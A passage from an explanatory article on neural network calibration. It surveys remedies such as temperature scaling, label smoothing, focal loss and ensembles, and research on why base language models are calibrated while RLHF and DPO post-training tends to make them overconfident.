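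The main limit of temperature scaling is that it applies the same T to every input. If a network is overconfident about some kinds of input and underconfident about others, the fitted T falls somewhere in between and leaves both errors in place. It does remove average over- or underconfidence, which Minderer and colleagues describe as typically a large fraction of the total calibration error. After they fitted a temperature to each of their networks, the newest families were still better calibrated than the older ones, so the remaining error reflects something about the networks that a single temperature cannot correct.

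### Why one parameter beat many

Guo and colleagues tested all of these corrections except two-class Platt scaling on their 19 pairings of a network with a dataset. The table gives the results for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet:

| Method | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 error | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.53% | 27.83% | 5.48% | 22.31% |
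| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% | 4.36% | 48.10% |
| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 28.41% | 4.77% | 22.94% |
| BBQ | 5.46% | 28.56% | 3.56% | 47.60% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 27.83% | 1.86% | 22.31% |
| Vector scaling | 1.32% | 27.82% | 2.23% | 22.56% |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% | no solution | no solution |

Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 19 pairings and was close to the lowest in most of the others. It reduced the ECE in every case but one, a classifier of news articles whose ECE was already below 1%. Histogram binning did slightly better on a few datasets, but it more than doubled the error rate on ImageNet, which rules it out there. The ImageNet validation set had 25,000 images for 1,000 classes, or about 25 positive examples for fitting each class's calibration function, which is probably too few to keep the classes in the right order.

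Temperature scaling can outperform matrix scaling even though it is the special case in which b is zero and W is 1/T along the diagonal. With unlimited validation data, matrix scaling could never have the higher log loss. But for CIFAR-100 it has to fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images, so it overfits and leaves the network worse calibrated than before. On CIFAR-10, where it has only 110 parameters, it reduced the ECE of the same kind of network from 4.6% to 1.0%, about as well as the other methods.

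Overfitting explains why matrix scaling failed, but not why one number was enough. Vector scaling fits a separate scaling factor for each of the 100 classes, and those factors came out nearly identical. Guo and colleagues concluded that "network miscalibration is intrinsically low dimensional". This agrees with the account of training in which log loss inflates all the logits together, since the natural way to correct that inflation is to divide them all by the same number.

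Temperature scaling is also the fastest method. Guo and colleagues' solver found T in about ten steps, which took a fraction of a second. Histogram binning and isotonic regression took roughly ten times as long, vector scaling at least a hundred times as long, and BBQ about a thousand. Researchers have since applied both temperature scaling and isotonic regression to chat models, where it is less obvious what to correct.

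### Label smoothing

Changes to training aim to prevent overconfidence from developing. They require training the network again, and each adds a setting to tune. Label smoothing, the most common, replaces the training target of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest with

target = (1 − α) · y + α / K

where y is the original target and α is a small number such as 0.1. With 100 classes and α = 0.1, the true class has a target of 0.901 and every other class 0.001. Targets below 1 keep the logits from growing without limit, as in the earlier two-class example. The extra computation is negligible.

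*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) compared label smoothing with temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, a 56-layer ResNet had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.150 after ordinary training, 0.024 with label smoothing and 0.021 with temperature scaling. For an English-to-German translation network, the figures were 0.056, 0.019 and 0.018. Label smoothing also improved the translations as measured by BLEU, the standard measure of overlap with a human reference, but worsened the log loss. Temperature scaling produced only a small part of the BLEU improvement, so better calibration was not the main reason for it.

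The benefit of label smoothing depends on how overconfident the network would otherwise have been. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 that was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.023, and label smoothing with α = 0.1 raised the ECE to 0.089. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, label smoothing left the ECE at about 0.15. But the best temperature fell from 1.4 to 0.7, which means the network went from overconfident to underconfident by about the same amount.

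Label smoothing can also make the logits less useful for later purposes such as distillation, in which a small "student" network trains on the probabilities of a larger "teacher". These probabilities carry information that the label lacks about which classes look alike. For example, a teacher may give a picture of a toy poodle some probability of being a miniature poodle and almost none of being a fish. Label smoothing sets the same target for every wrong class, and Müller and colleagues found that it largely erases these differences. In a test with handwritten digits, smoothing lowered the teacher's error rate from 0.67% to 0.59% but raised its student's from 0.74% to 0.91%.

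A later study, *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021), narrows this finding. It confirms that smoothing erases some relative information between logits, but in its experiments on images and translation, smoothing and distillation were generally compatible. Smoothing stopped helping when there were many classes or some classes had very few examples.

Label smoothing's damage to discrimination bears more directly on confidence. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) studied systems that reject their least confident predictions, for example by passing them to a human. The researchers trained two image classifiers on ImageNet and a network that labels each pixel of a street scene, varying only the smoothing strength α. As α increased, confidence became less reliable for ranking correct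 predictions above wrong ones. To keep the error rate among accepted ImageNet predictions at 1%, the smoothed networks had to reject nearly every image. In one street scene, networks trained with and without smoothing both mistook part of a sidewalk for road, but the smoothed network's confidence in that region was extremely high while the other's was low.

At first sight smoothing should not affect the ranking, because it shrinks every true probability by the same rule. Xia and colleagues explain the result through the training updates. Each update moves a logit in proportion to the difference between the target and the predicted probability. Let c be the true chance that the network's leading class is correct. The average target for that class is c in ordinary training and (1 − α)c + α/K with smoothing, so smoothing adds a downward push of

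α(c − 1/K)

With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the downward push on the leading logit is 0.095 when the prediction has a 95% chance of being right and 0.030 when it has a 30% chance. Smoothing thus holds down the leading logit more when the prediction is more likely to be right. A network that fitted the data perfectly would still rank its predictions correctly, because its outputs would match the smoothed probabilities, which preserve the ranking. But real networks fit some inputs badly, and the unequal pushes distort the ranking for those inputs.

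A simple fix is to normalize each input's logits by their overall size before ranking the inputs. This makes the uncertainty score rise with the leading logit, which offsets the unequal pushes. In Xia and colleagues' tests, it effectively reversed the damage. A single temperature probably would not reverse it, because it rescales every input's logits by the same factor.

### Mixup and focal loss

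Mixup trains the network on blends of two random examples, with the labels blended in the same proportion:

x = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ  and  y = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The program draws a new λ between 0 and 1 each time, from a distribution whose parameter α sets how strong the blending is. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog has targets of 0.7 and 0.3, so very large logits increase the loss, as with label smoothing. The same blend also rarely appears twice in training, which makes memorization hard.

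Thulasidasan and colleagues separated these two effects by blending the images but giving each blend the full label of the nearer image. This did not give the calibration benefit of full mixup, so the soft labels account for a large part of that benefit. Mixup adds very little training time. With α = 0.4, it raised the accuracy of their ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 95.1% to 96.2% and lowered the ECE from 0.023 to 0.019. With α = 1, accuracy was nearly as high, but the network was underconfident and its ECE rose to 0.10. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports the objection that mixup does not necessarily improve calibration, because the blended inputs carry their own uncertainty, which also affects calibration.

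Focal loss keeps the original labels and changes the penalty. If the network gives the true class probability p, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ · ln p

With γ = 0 this is log loss. With γ = 3 and p = 0.9, the first factor is 0.001, and the update to the last layer is about 0.4% of its size under log loss. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that the general form of this loss also rewards spreading probability over several classes, and that γ sets the strength of the reward. If γ is too large, the updates vanish while the network's confidence is still low, and training fails. They therefore used γ = 5 for examples with p below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest.

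For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, this schedule cut the ECE from 17.5% to 4.5% at the same error rate of about 23%. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 2.0%, compared with 3.4% for the network trained on log loss. The focal-loss network had the lower ECE after temperature scaling in all 11 combinations of network and dataset tested.

Unlike log loss, focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If the true probability of one of two classes is 0.8, the prediction that minimizes the expected focal loss with γ = 3 is about 0.59. Focal loss works because this pull toward underconfidence offsets the overconfidence that comes from memorizing the training set, but the two effects may differ in size. On a set of movie reviews, focal loss raised the ECE from 7.4% to 9.2%, and the best temperature afterward was 0.7, which indicates underconfidence.

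### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained separately on the same task. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed the method for estimating uncertainty and recommended training each network with a proper scoring rule. The networks differ because each starts from different random weights. They tend to agree on inputs like those in the training data and disagree on others, which lowers the ensemble's confidence. If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the ensemble gives them 0.55 and 0.45, so it is much less confident than either network.

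An ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever the members predict different classes. Its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. Averaging the members' predictions therefore reduces overconfidence, but it can also make an ensemble of well-calibrated members underconfident. This may be one reason studies disagree about whether ensembles are better calibrated than their members.

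An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the computation and storage of one. Monte Carlo dropout stores only one network, though each prediction still requires a separate run for every result it averages. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off for predictions. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network repeatedly with different units missing, and averages the results, as if the thinned networks formed an ensemble.

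### When the test data differ from the training data

The remedies so far have mostly faced test data of the same kind as the training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested them on damaged pictures. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of intensity to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which gave 80 damaged versions of each set. T came from undamaged validation images. The ensembles had ten members, and dropout averaged 128 runs. The table gives the median ECE over the damaged versions and the upper quartile, the value that the worst quarter exceeded:

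| Method | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 upper quartile | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the damage increased. Temperature scaling still helped, but its advantage over no correction shrank in the harder cases, and on ImageNet its median ECE was more than twice the ensemble's. This is because T is fitted to the validation data and then stays fixed. In the two-class example, T = 1.44 sets the confidence at 0.8 because 80% of the validation answers are right. If damage lowers the accuracy to 60% and the logits stay the same, the confidence is still 0.8 and the ECE is 0.2. An ensemble is somewhat protected because its members'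 predictions differ more on unfamiliar inputs. Only the ensemble was consistently less confident on news articles from topics absent from the training data than on articles from familiar topics.

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles do better only because they contain more weights. Doubling the number of filters in single networks did not improve calibration under moderate and heavy damage. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first five members, so an ensemble can get most of the benefit with half the compute of those in the table.

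The ranking of methods varied. On a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, the researchers randomly replaced some of the categories that described each ad. Temperature scaling then gave a median ECE of 0.113, worse than the uncorrected network's 0.097. Dropout had the lowest ECE, at 0.085. The ensemble had the best median Brier score, but its ECE was no better than the uncorrected network's.

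Ovadia and colleagues compared remedies and found that good calibration on ordinary test data did not usually carry over to shifted data. Minderer and colleagues compared architectures and found that the networks that were best calibrated on ordinary images were also the best calibrated on several shifted test sets. The two results are compatible, because a correction fitted to one dataset may be specific to it, while a difference between networks may persist across datasets.

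Artificial blur and noise may not represent the changes that occur in deployment. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used natural changes, such as X-rays from other scanners, tissue samples with other stains and wildlife photographs from other places. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks and combined five training losses with ten corrections. After correction, no special loss consistently beat plain log loss, so the advantage that Mukhoti and colleagues found for focal loss did not persist in this broader test. Without correction, label smoothing combined with a penalty on concentrated probabilities worked best on shifted data. For networks trained from scratch, it had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them it halved the ECE of ordinary training.

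Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective correction for single networks was to add photographs of textures, such as fabric or bark, to the validation set, amounting to about a tenth of the set. The textures were unrelated to the tasks, yet they improved calibration on shifted data for every method. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for such shifts, but on several tasks it worsened calibration on ordinary test data. This is probably because the unfamiliar pictures lower the fitted confidence for all inputs, which suits shifted data, where accuracy is lower, but leaves the network underconfident on ordinary data.

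Networks that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, whichever correction they received, and ensembles were better calibrated than single networks. Fitting a temperature to each ensemble member before averaging gave lower calibration error on shifted data, while fitting one after averaging often gave lower error on ordinary data. Averaging calibrated members may make the ensemble somewhat underconfident, and the overconfidence caused by shift would then cancel part of that error. Adding textures often made ensembles worse on both kinds of data, perhaps because it lowered their confidence a second time. Roschewitz and colleagues obtained their best overall calibration from ensembles of pretrained networks, each with its own temperature fitted on ordinary validation images.

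## Why base language models tend to be calibrated

Base language models train on log loss, as image classifiers do, yet their probabilities are often accurate without correction. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues showed this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) for four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options. One prompt contained the question "Who was the first president of the United States?", three names marked (A), (B) and (C), and then the word "Answer:". The next token should be a letter, and the probability the model assigns to each letter is its confidence in that option.

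The questions came from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and from MMLU and three other tests. The largest model was well calibrated in this format, even on tests that were difficult for it. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and also improved when the prompt included five solved examples. Within BIG-Bench, however, tasks with higher accuracy did not have noticeably lower calibration error.

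Calibration depended heavily on the question format. It was poorer in BIG-Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and makes the model write out its choice in full. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy on MMLU dropped sharply and calibration became much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Twenty examples in the prompt did not help. To use "none of the above" correctly, a model has to judge whether each answer is right, not just compare the answers. The largest model did better at such judgments when the prompt showed one proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. It was then well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

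Newer base models give similar results. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU and measured ECEs between 0.040 and 0.103. These figures cover the probabilities of all four options, which makes the models look somewhat better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues note that the ECE is larger when it covers only the most probable option. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had the highest ECE of the six, at 0.103, while the 4-billion-parameter one had 0.062.

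### From tokens to meanings

A multiple-choice letter is a single token, but a free-form answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose someone asks a weak base model for the capital of France. It gives a probability of 0.4 to "Paris", 0.2 to "It's Paris", 0.1 to "The capital of France is Paris" and 0.3 to various ways of saying "Rome". No single wording has a probability above 0.4, yet the model will name Paris 70% of the time. The probability of the first token doesn't show how confident the model is in Paris either, since an answer that starts with "The" could end with either city.

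Measures that depend on exact wording can therefore make a base model look badly calibrated. For example, *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.220 for the base model Qwen2.5-3B and 0.173 for Qwen2.5-7B when sorting users' requests by purpose, without examples in the prompt. The confidence came from the summed log-probabilities of all the tokens in a label. This sum depends on the label's length, so the ECE figures may reflect the measure as much as the models.

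Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, avoid the problem by grouping answers that have the same meaning. For a question x, the probability of a meaning k is the total probability of all the answers z that express it:

P(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), over all z with meaning k

The model's answer is the most probable meaning, and that meaning's probability is the model's confidence. Nobody can list every possible wording of a meaning, so the researchers estimate the confidence by sampling many answers to the same question. If 35 of 50 answers name Paris, the estimated confidence is 0.7. This is a form of sampling agreement, the share of repeated answers to one question that have the same meaning.

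There is no obvious reason for this number to be calibrated, since the pretraining loss scores the probability of each token, not of groups of answers with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation with one proved step and two conjectured ones.

### Calibration means that no simple reweighting helps

The proved step builds on a result about ordinary classifiers. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when relabeling its probabilities, for example replacing every 0.7 with 0.6, cannot lower its expected loss under a strictly proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, the best single prediction for all the cases given 0.7 is the share of them that are positive, so relabeling 0.7 helps only if that share is not 70%. A model can therefore be calibrated even if its loss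 is far above the lowest possible, as long as relabeling alone cannot reduce that loss.

The correction has to change the probabilities of whole answers, because a language model does not output its confidence in a meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues use the example of a model that is right only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. The correction multiplies the probability of every wording of the most likely meaning by 0.643, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. This lowers that meaning's total probability from 0.7 to 0.6 and preserves the relative probabilities of the wordings within each meaning.

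This change lowers the log loss. When the correct answer is in the leading group, its probability falls to 0.857 of what it was, which raises the loss by 0.154. When the correct answer is in another group, its probability grows by a third, which lowers the loss by 0.288. The average change is

0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023

The reweighting depends only on the model's confidence and on which wordings belong to the leading group, not on which answers are correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on its leading answers exactly when no reweighting of this kind lowers its expected log loss. The theorem holds for any way of grouping answers, and a more general version shows that a model is close to calibrated exactly when such reweightings can lower the loss only slightly. However, the possible reduction shrinks roughly with the square of the calibration error,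 so training only weakly corrects small errors. If the model were right 69% of the time at a confidence of 70%, the best reweighting would lower the loss by only 0.0002.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a shorter argument for a weaker conclusion. Suppose we take every text to which a model gives more than some fixed probability, multiply its probability by a factor s, and rescale the distribution to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the log loss with respect to s is the share of such texts in the model's own output minus their share in real text. If the two shares differ, a slight change in s lowers the loss, so the model is not at a minimum. This argument covers a single threshold, while the ECE compares confidence with accuracy at every level.

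### Why training might use up the easy gains

The theorem does not establish whether real models satisfy its condition. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that pretraining leaves a base model with no easily learned reweighting that would lower its log loss. This assumption comes from Błasiok and colleagues, who reason that a simple correction amounts to adding a few layers to a deep network, and that if this could noticeably reduce the loss, further training would probably find it.

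Calibration depends heavily on what the model can represent, and Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which logistic regression is miscalibrated. One class is spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and an equally common second class is spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit an S-shaped curve, so it predicts values on both sides of 0.5 in the middle region. Replacing just those predictions with 0.5 would lower the loss, but no setting of the model's weights can produce that change.

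Deep networks are more flexible, and *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result about the network with the lowest squared error among all networks with n units. For all but at most 1,000 values of n, this network has no calibration error above 0.1 that a network of eight units could detect. If it had such an error, adding about ten units to correct it would lower the squared error by more than 0.01. The lowest achievable squared error lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with n, which limits how many sizes allow an improvement this large. The proof does not show that ordinary training finds the best network of each size, so it makes the conjecture more plausible without establishing it.

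### Which corrections a language model can learn

The remaining question is when a reweighting of whole answers is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting at the first token, before the answer exists. Let r be the factor for the leading group, 0.643 in the example, and let g be the chance that an answer will end in that group if it continues with a given token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the model can carry out the reweighting by multiplying the probability of each possible next token by

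1 + (r − 1) · g

and rescaling. In the Paris example, the first token "Paris" has g = 1 and a factor of 0.643, while "Rome" has g = 0 and a factor of 1. Suppose that 70% of the answers that begin with "The" go on to name Paris. Then "The" has a factor of 0.75, and rescaling brings it back to its original probability. This makes sense because that opening says nothing about the city, and the model can make the adjustment later in the sentence.

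The formula shows that a model that can already estimate g needs little extra computation to make the correction. It does not show that training will produce the correction, which remains a conjecture. The estimate is probably hardest at the start, when only the question is available. The main hypothesis is therefore that a base model will be calibrated on questions for which it can predict, before writing anything, how its own answers will be distributed over meanings, even if it cannot identify which answer is right. This prediction should be easy for "What is the capital of France?", but the model may be unable to make it for a math problem that takes ten steps to solve.

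### Testing the explanation

Nakkiran and colleagues derived three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Post-trained models may lose their calibration, because reinforcement learning and DPO do not minimize log loss on text. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before the answer, may also break calibration, because the model cannot predict its answer in advance.

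The experiments included more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Of the four datasets, GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level math problems, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on the math problems, with step-by-step reasoning. Every prompt included five examples in the desired style.

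For each question, the researchers drew 50 answers at a sampling temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They compared most math answers by extracting the final result. For the other answers, a separate language model reduced each one to a short form, and for the factual questions it also judged which ones meant the same. They measured calibration with a version of the ECE that smooths over neighboring confidence levels instead of sorting answers into bins. The results largely matched the predictions:

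| Model | Style of answer | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Phrase or sentence | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base | Reasoning | May be miscalibrated | Underconfident on both math datasets |
| Post-trained | Phrase or sentence | May be miscalibrated | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Post-trained | Reasoning | May be miscalibrated | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

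Only the first prediction could clearly have failed, because the theory also allows post-trained and reasoning models to be calibrated. That prediction held even for base models with a billion parameters or fewer, and more accurate base models were not better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities models gave to lettered answer options rather than how often freely written answers agreed.

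The comparison of base and post-trained models mixes many differences in training, so Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this result, because supervised fine-tuning still minimizes log loss on text and DPO does not. However, the comparison covers only one lineage of models. Nakkiran and colleagues write in the abstract of the conference version that "instruction-tuning procedures systematically break this calibration", which is broader than the Mistral comparison supports.

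### Why reasoning makes base models underconfident

On math problems, base models that reasoned step by step were right more often than their confidence indicated, because the method measured confidence as the share of 50 solutions that agreed on an answer. If 30 solutions to a problem arrive at 72, while the other 20 contain various slips and arrive at many different numbers, the confidence in 72 is 0.6. On GSM8K, however, the most common answer was almost always right, even when its lead was weak and confidence was well below 100%.

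In this example, 0.6 accurately estimates the chance that a single solution drawn at random is right, but it is too low as confidence in the answer that wins the vote. A reweighting that favored 72 would lower the log loss, but to apply it from the first token, the model would need to predict which answer its solutions would favor, and it usually can't do that without working through the problem. The base models were calibrated on the same datasets when they gave the answer immediately, so the mathematics itself is not the obstacle.

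Nakkiran and colleagues also tested directly whether models can predict their own answers. They added a small set of trainable weights (LoRA) to each of five Qwen2.5 base models. They trained these weights on GSM8K to produce, from the question alone, the same distribution of final answers as the original model. When the original model reasoned before answering, the added weights had to predict its final answer without the reasoning steps. Where the added weights came close to the original distribution, the original model was well calibrated. The match was poor when models reasoned before answering and when the smallest model answered in sentences, and calibration error was also high in these cases. The test covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one dataset, and much of the correlation comes from the difference between reasoning and direct answers.

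An earlier experiment also suggests that, before it starts writing, a model has useful information about whether its answer will be right. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained their largest model to predict, from the question alone, the share that would be right. On new trivia questions, its predictions were very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. On other kinds of tasks, they were often badly calibrated, mostly because they were too low. The model therefore needed training on similar questions to predict accurate probabilities.

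### Where the explanation applies

The theory also fits the overconfident image classifiers of 2017, whose training loss kept falling while their loss on new data rose. Błasiok and colleagues argue that the two losses fall together when newer models are trained on massive datasets. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models stop training before the validation loss rises.

Strictly, the theory predicts calibration only on the text a model trained on. To extend it to a set of trivia questions, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that the training text contains enough similar material and that the model can recognize this kind of question. The theory covers only the model's most probable answer, because accurate probabilities for every possible answer would require far more corrections than a model could learn. It also applies only to the model's unaltered probabilities. A sampling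 temperature below 1 usually makes the sampled answers agree more, which raises the confidence without making the model more accurate.

Questions that invite common misconceptions are a likely exception. If the training text often repeats a false belief, a model can match the text well and still be confidently wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built from such questions. Kadavath and colleagues had found their largest model well calibrated on TruthfulQA, but their prompt listed the possible answers, including the true one.

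## What post-training does to a chat model's confidence

The best-known evidence that post-training can harm calibration is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They plot the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options A to D on part of MMLU, before and after post-training. The base model's ECE was 0.007, which is close to perfect, and the post-trained model's was 0.074. Post-training did improve results on TruthfulQA, where the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 and the post-trained model was much better. OpenAI did not explain the loss of calibration. The diagrams compare the model only before and after post-training as a whole, so they do not show which stage caused the loss.

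Kadavath and colleagues had seen something similar a year earlier in a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities looked very poorly calibrated on three sets of questions, but dividing the logits by a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on all three. At that temperature, a probability of 0.95 for one of two options becomes 0.76. Since the same temperature worked for all three sets, RLHF probably sharpened all the probabilities by a similar factor and left most of the information in them intact. The experiment was a quick one, and the researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

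*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, one trained with RLHF and three with DPO. On 2,000 multiple-choice questions, the models' expected calibration errors (ECEs) were between 14% and 20%. Fitting a temperature to each model lowered this to between 6% and 11%, which is still considerable. The models are not a fair sample, because the researchers chose them partly for their poor calibration and left out Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose calibration was decent in their tests.

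### Why rewards concentrate probability

Pretraining and reinforcement learning have different optima. Suppose that on a group of questions that a model cannot tell apart, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. The model writes A with probability q and B otherwise, and each right answer earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time, answer B is right the other 40%, and the model gives A a probability of q. The expected accuracy of a sampled answer is highest at q = 1, while the expected log loss is lowest at q = 0.6. Raising q from 0.6 to 1 increases accuracy from 52% to 60%, which helps a user who wants one answer, but the model then gives A a probability of 1 when A is right only 60% of the time.

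The expected reward is linear in q, so unless the line is flat, its maximum is at one end. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the expected score is curved and can have its best value anywhere in between. Reward for correct answers is therefore not a proper scoring rule for the model's probabilities, so the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues does not predict calibration after reinforcement learning.

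The same thing happens when the reward comes from human preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses, one of which 51% of people prefer. An accurate reward model scores that response slightly higher, so a language model that only maximizes the reward will always write it and never the one the minority prefers. The researchers call this "preference collapse."

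In practice, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, multiplied by a number β. The best trained model then satisfies

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(reward of y / β)

In the example, A starts with a probability of 0.6, and the average rewards are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Training to the optimum raises the probability of A to 0.65 if β is 1, to 0.92 if β is 0.1, and to 0.99 if β is 0.05. The penalty keeps the probability of A below 1, but the model is overconfident at any finite β.

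The problem remains even with a perfect reward model. Suppose that 60% of people prefer response A, that the reward model reproduces this share exactly, and that the starting model also favors A by 60 to 40. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the two sets of odds, and the trained model favors A by 69 to 31. To avoid this, the 2024 paper replaces the penalty with one that encourages varied responses, so that the optimum matches people's preferences. At β = 1, this brought Llama-2-7B 29% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did, and OPT-1.3B 41% closer. The experiment supports the view that the objective itself concentrates probability, but it measured agreement with preferences, not correctness.

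The formula also suggests when a single temperature would be enough to undo the effect of training. If the reward for each answer equals c times the logarithm of its old probability, the new probability is proportional to the old one raised to the power 1 + c/β, which gives the starting distribution at a temperature of 1/(1 + c/β). With c/β = 1.5, training would act like a temperature of 0.4, and dividing the logits by 2.5 would undo it exactly. Real rewards may not follow this pattern. If a reward model gives extra reward to a certain style or type of answer, training changes the order of the answers as well as the sharpness of their distribution, and no temperature can restore the order.

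DPO can concentrate probability in the same way. Its loss for one pair of responses is

−ln(1 / (1 + exp(−u)))

where u is β times the growth, since the start of training, in the log-ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's. The loss keeps falling as u grows, just as a classifier's log loss keeps falling once it has fitted its training examples. If 60% of people would prefer the first response but the dataset contains only one person's choice, nothing in the loss for that pair stops the ratio from growing.

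Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue that this one-sidedness carries over to pairs the model has not seen, and from there to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. The overconfidence of their four models is consistent with this account, but they did not vary the preference training to test it. Nakkiran and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the preference stage matters. Of their three versions of Mistral-7B, only the DPO version was miscalibrated.

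Confidence in a free-form answer rises only when probability moves to it from answers with different meanings, not from other wordings of the same answer. This can happen even when a question has several right answers. For example, a base model asked to name a French river may spread its probability over the Seine, the Loire and the Rhône, while a post-trained model may nearly always name the Loire. Agreement between samples then rises to almost 1 without any change in accuracy, and a user can no longer take high agreement as a sign that the other answers were wrong.

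### Rewards for confident wording

Post-training also affects how confident a model sounds. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a public reward model to score different openings for answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" averaged −1.86. Reinforcement learning with this reward model would favor plain statements over emphatic ones and discourage hedging most strongly.

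Zhou and colleagues then searched the four preference datasets used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected responses and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected responses, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The annotators thus had a small bias against uncertainty, which the reward model seems to have enlarged, but no preference for certainty itself. The researchers also compared models from successive stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the supervised fine-tuned version hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version used emphatic phrases more often than it hedged.

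A model that has stopped hedging sounds sure of every answer, because readers treat a plain answer much like an emphatic one. In a trivia game with 25 participants, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

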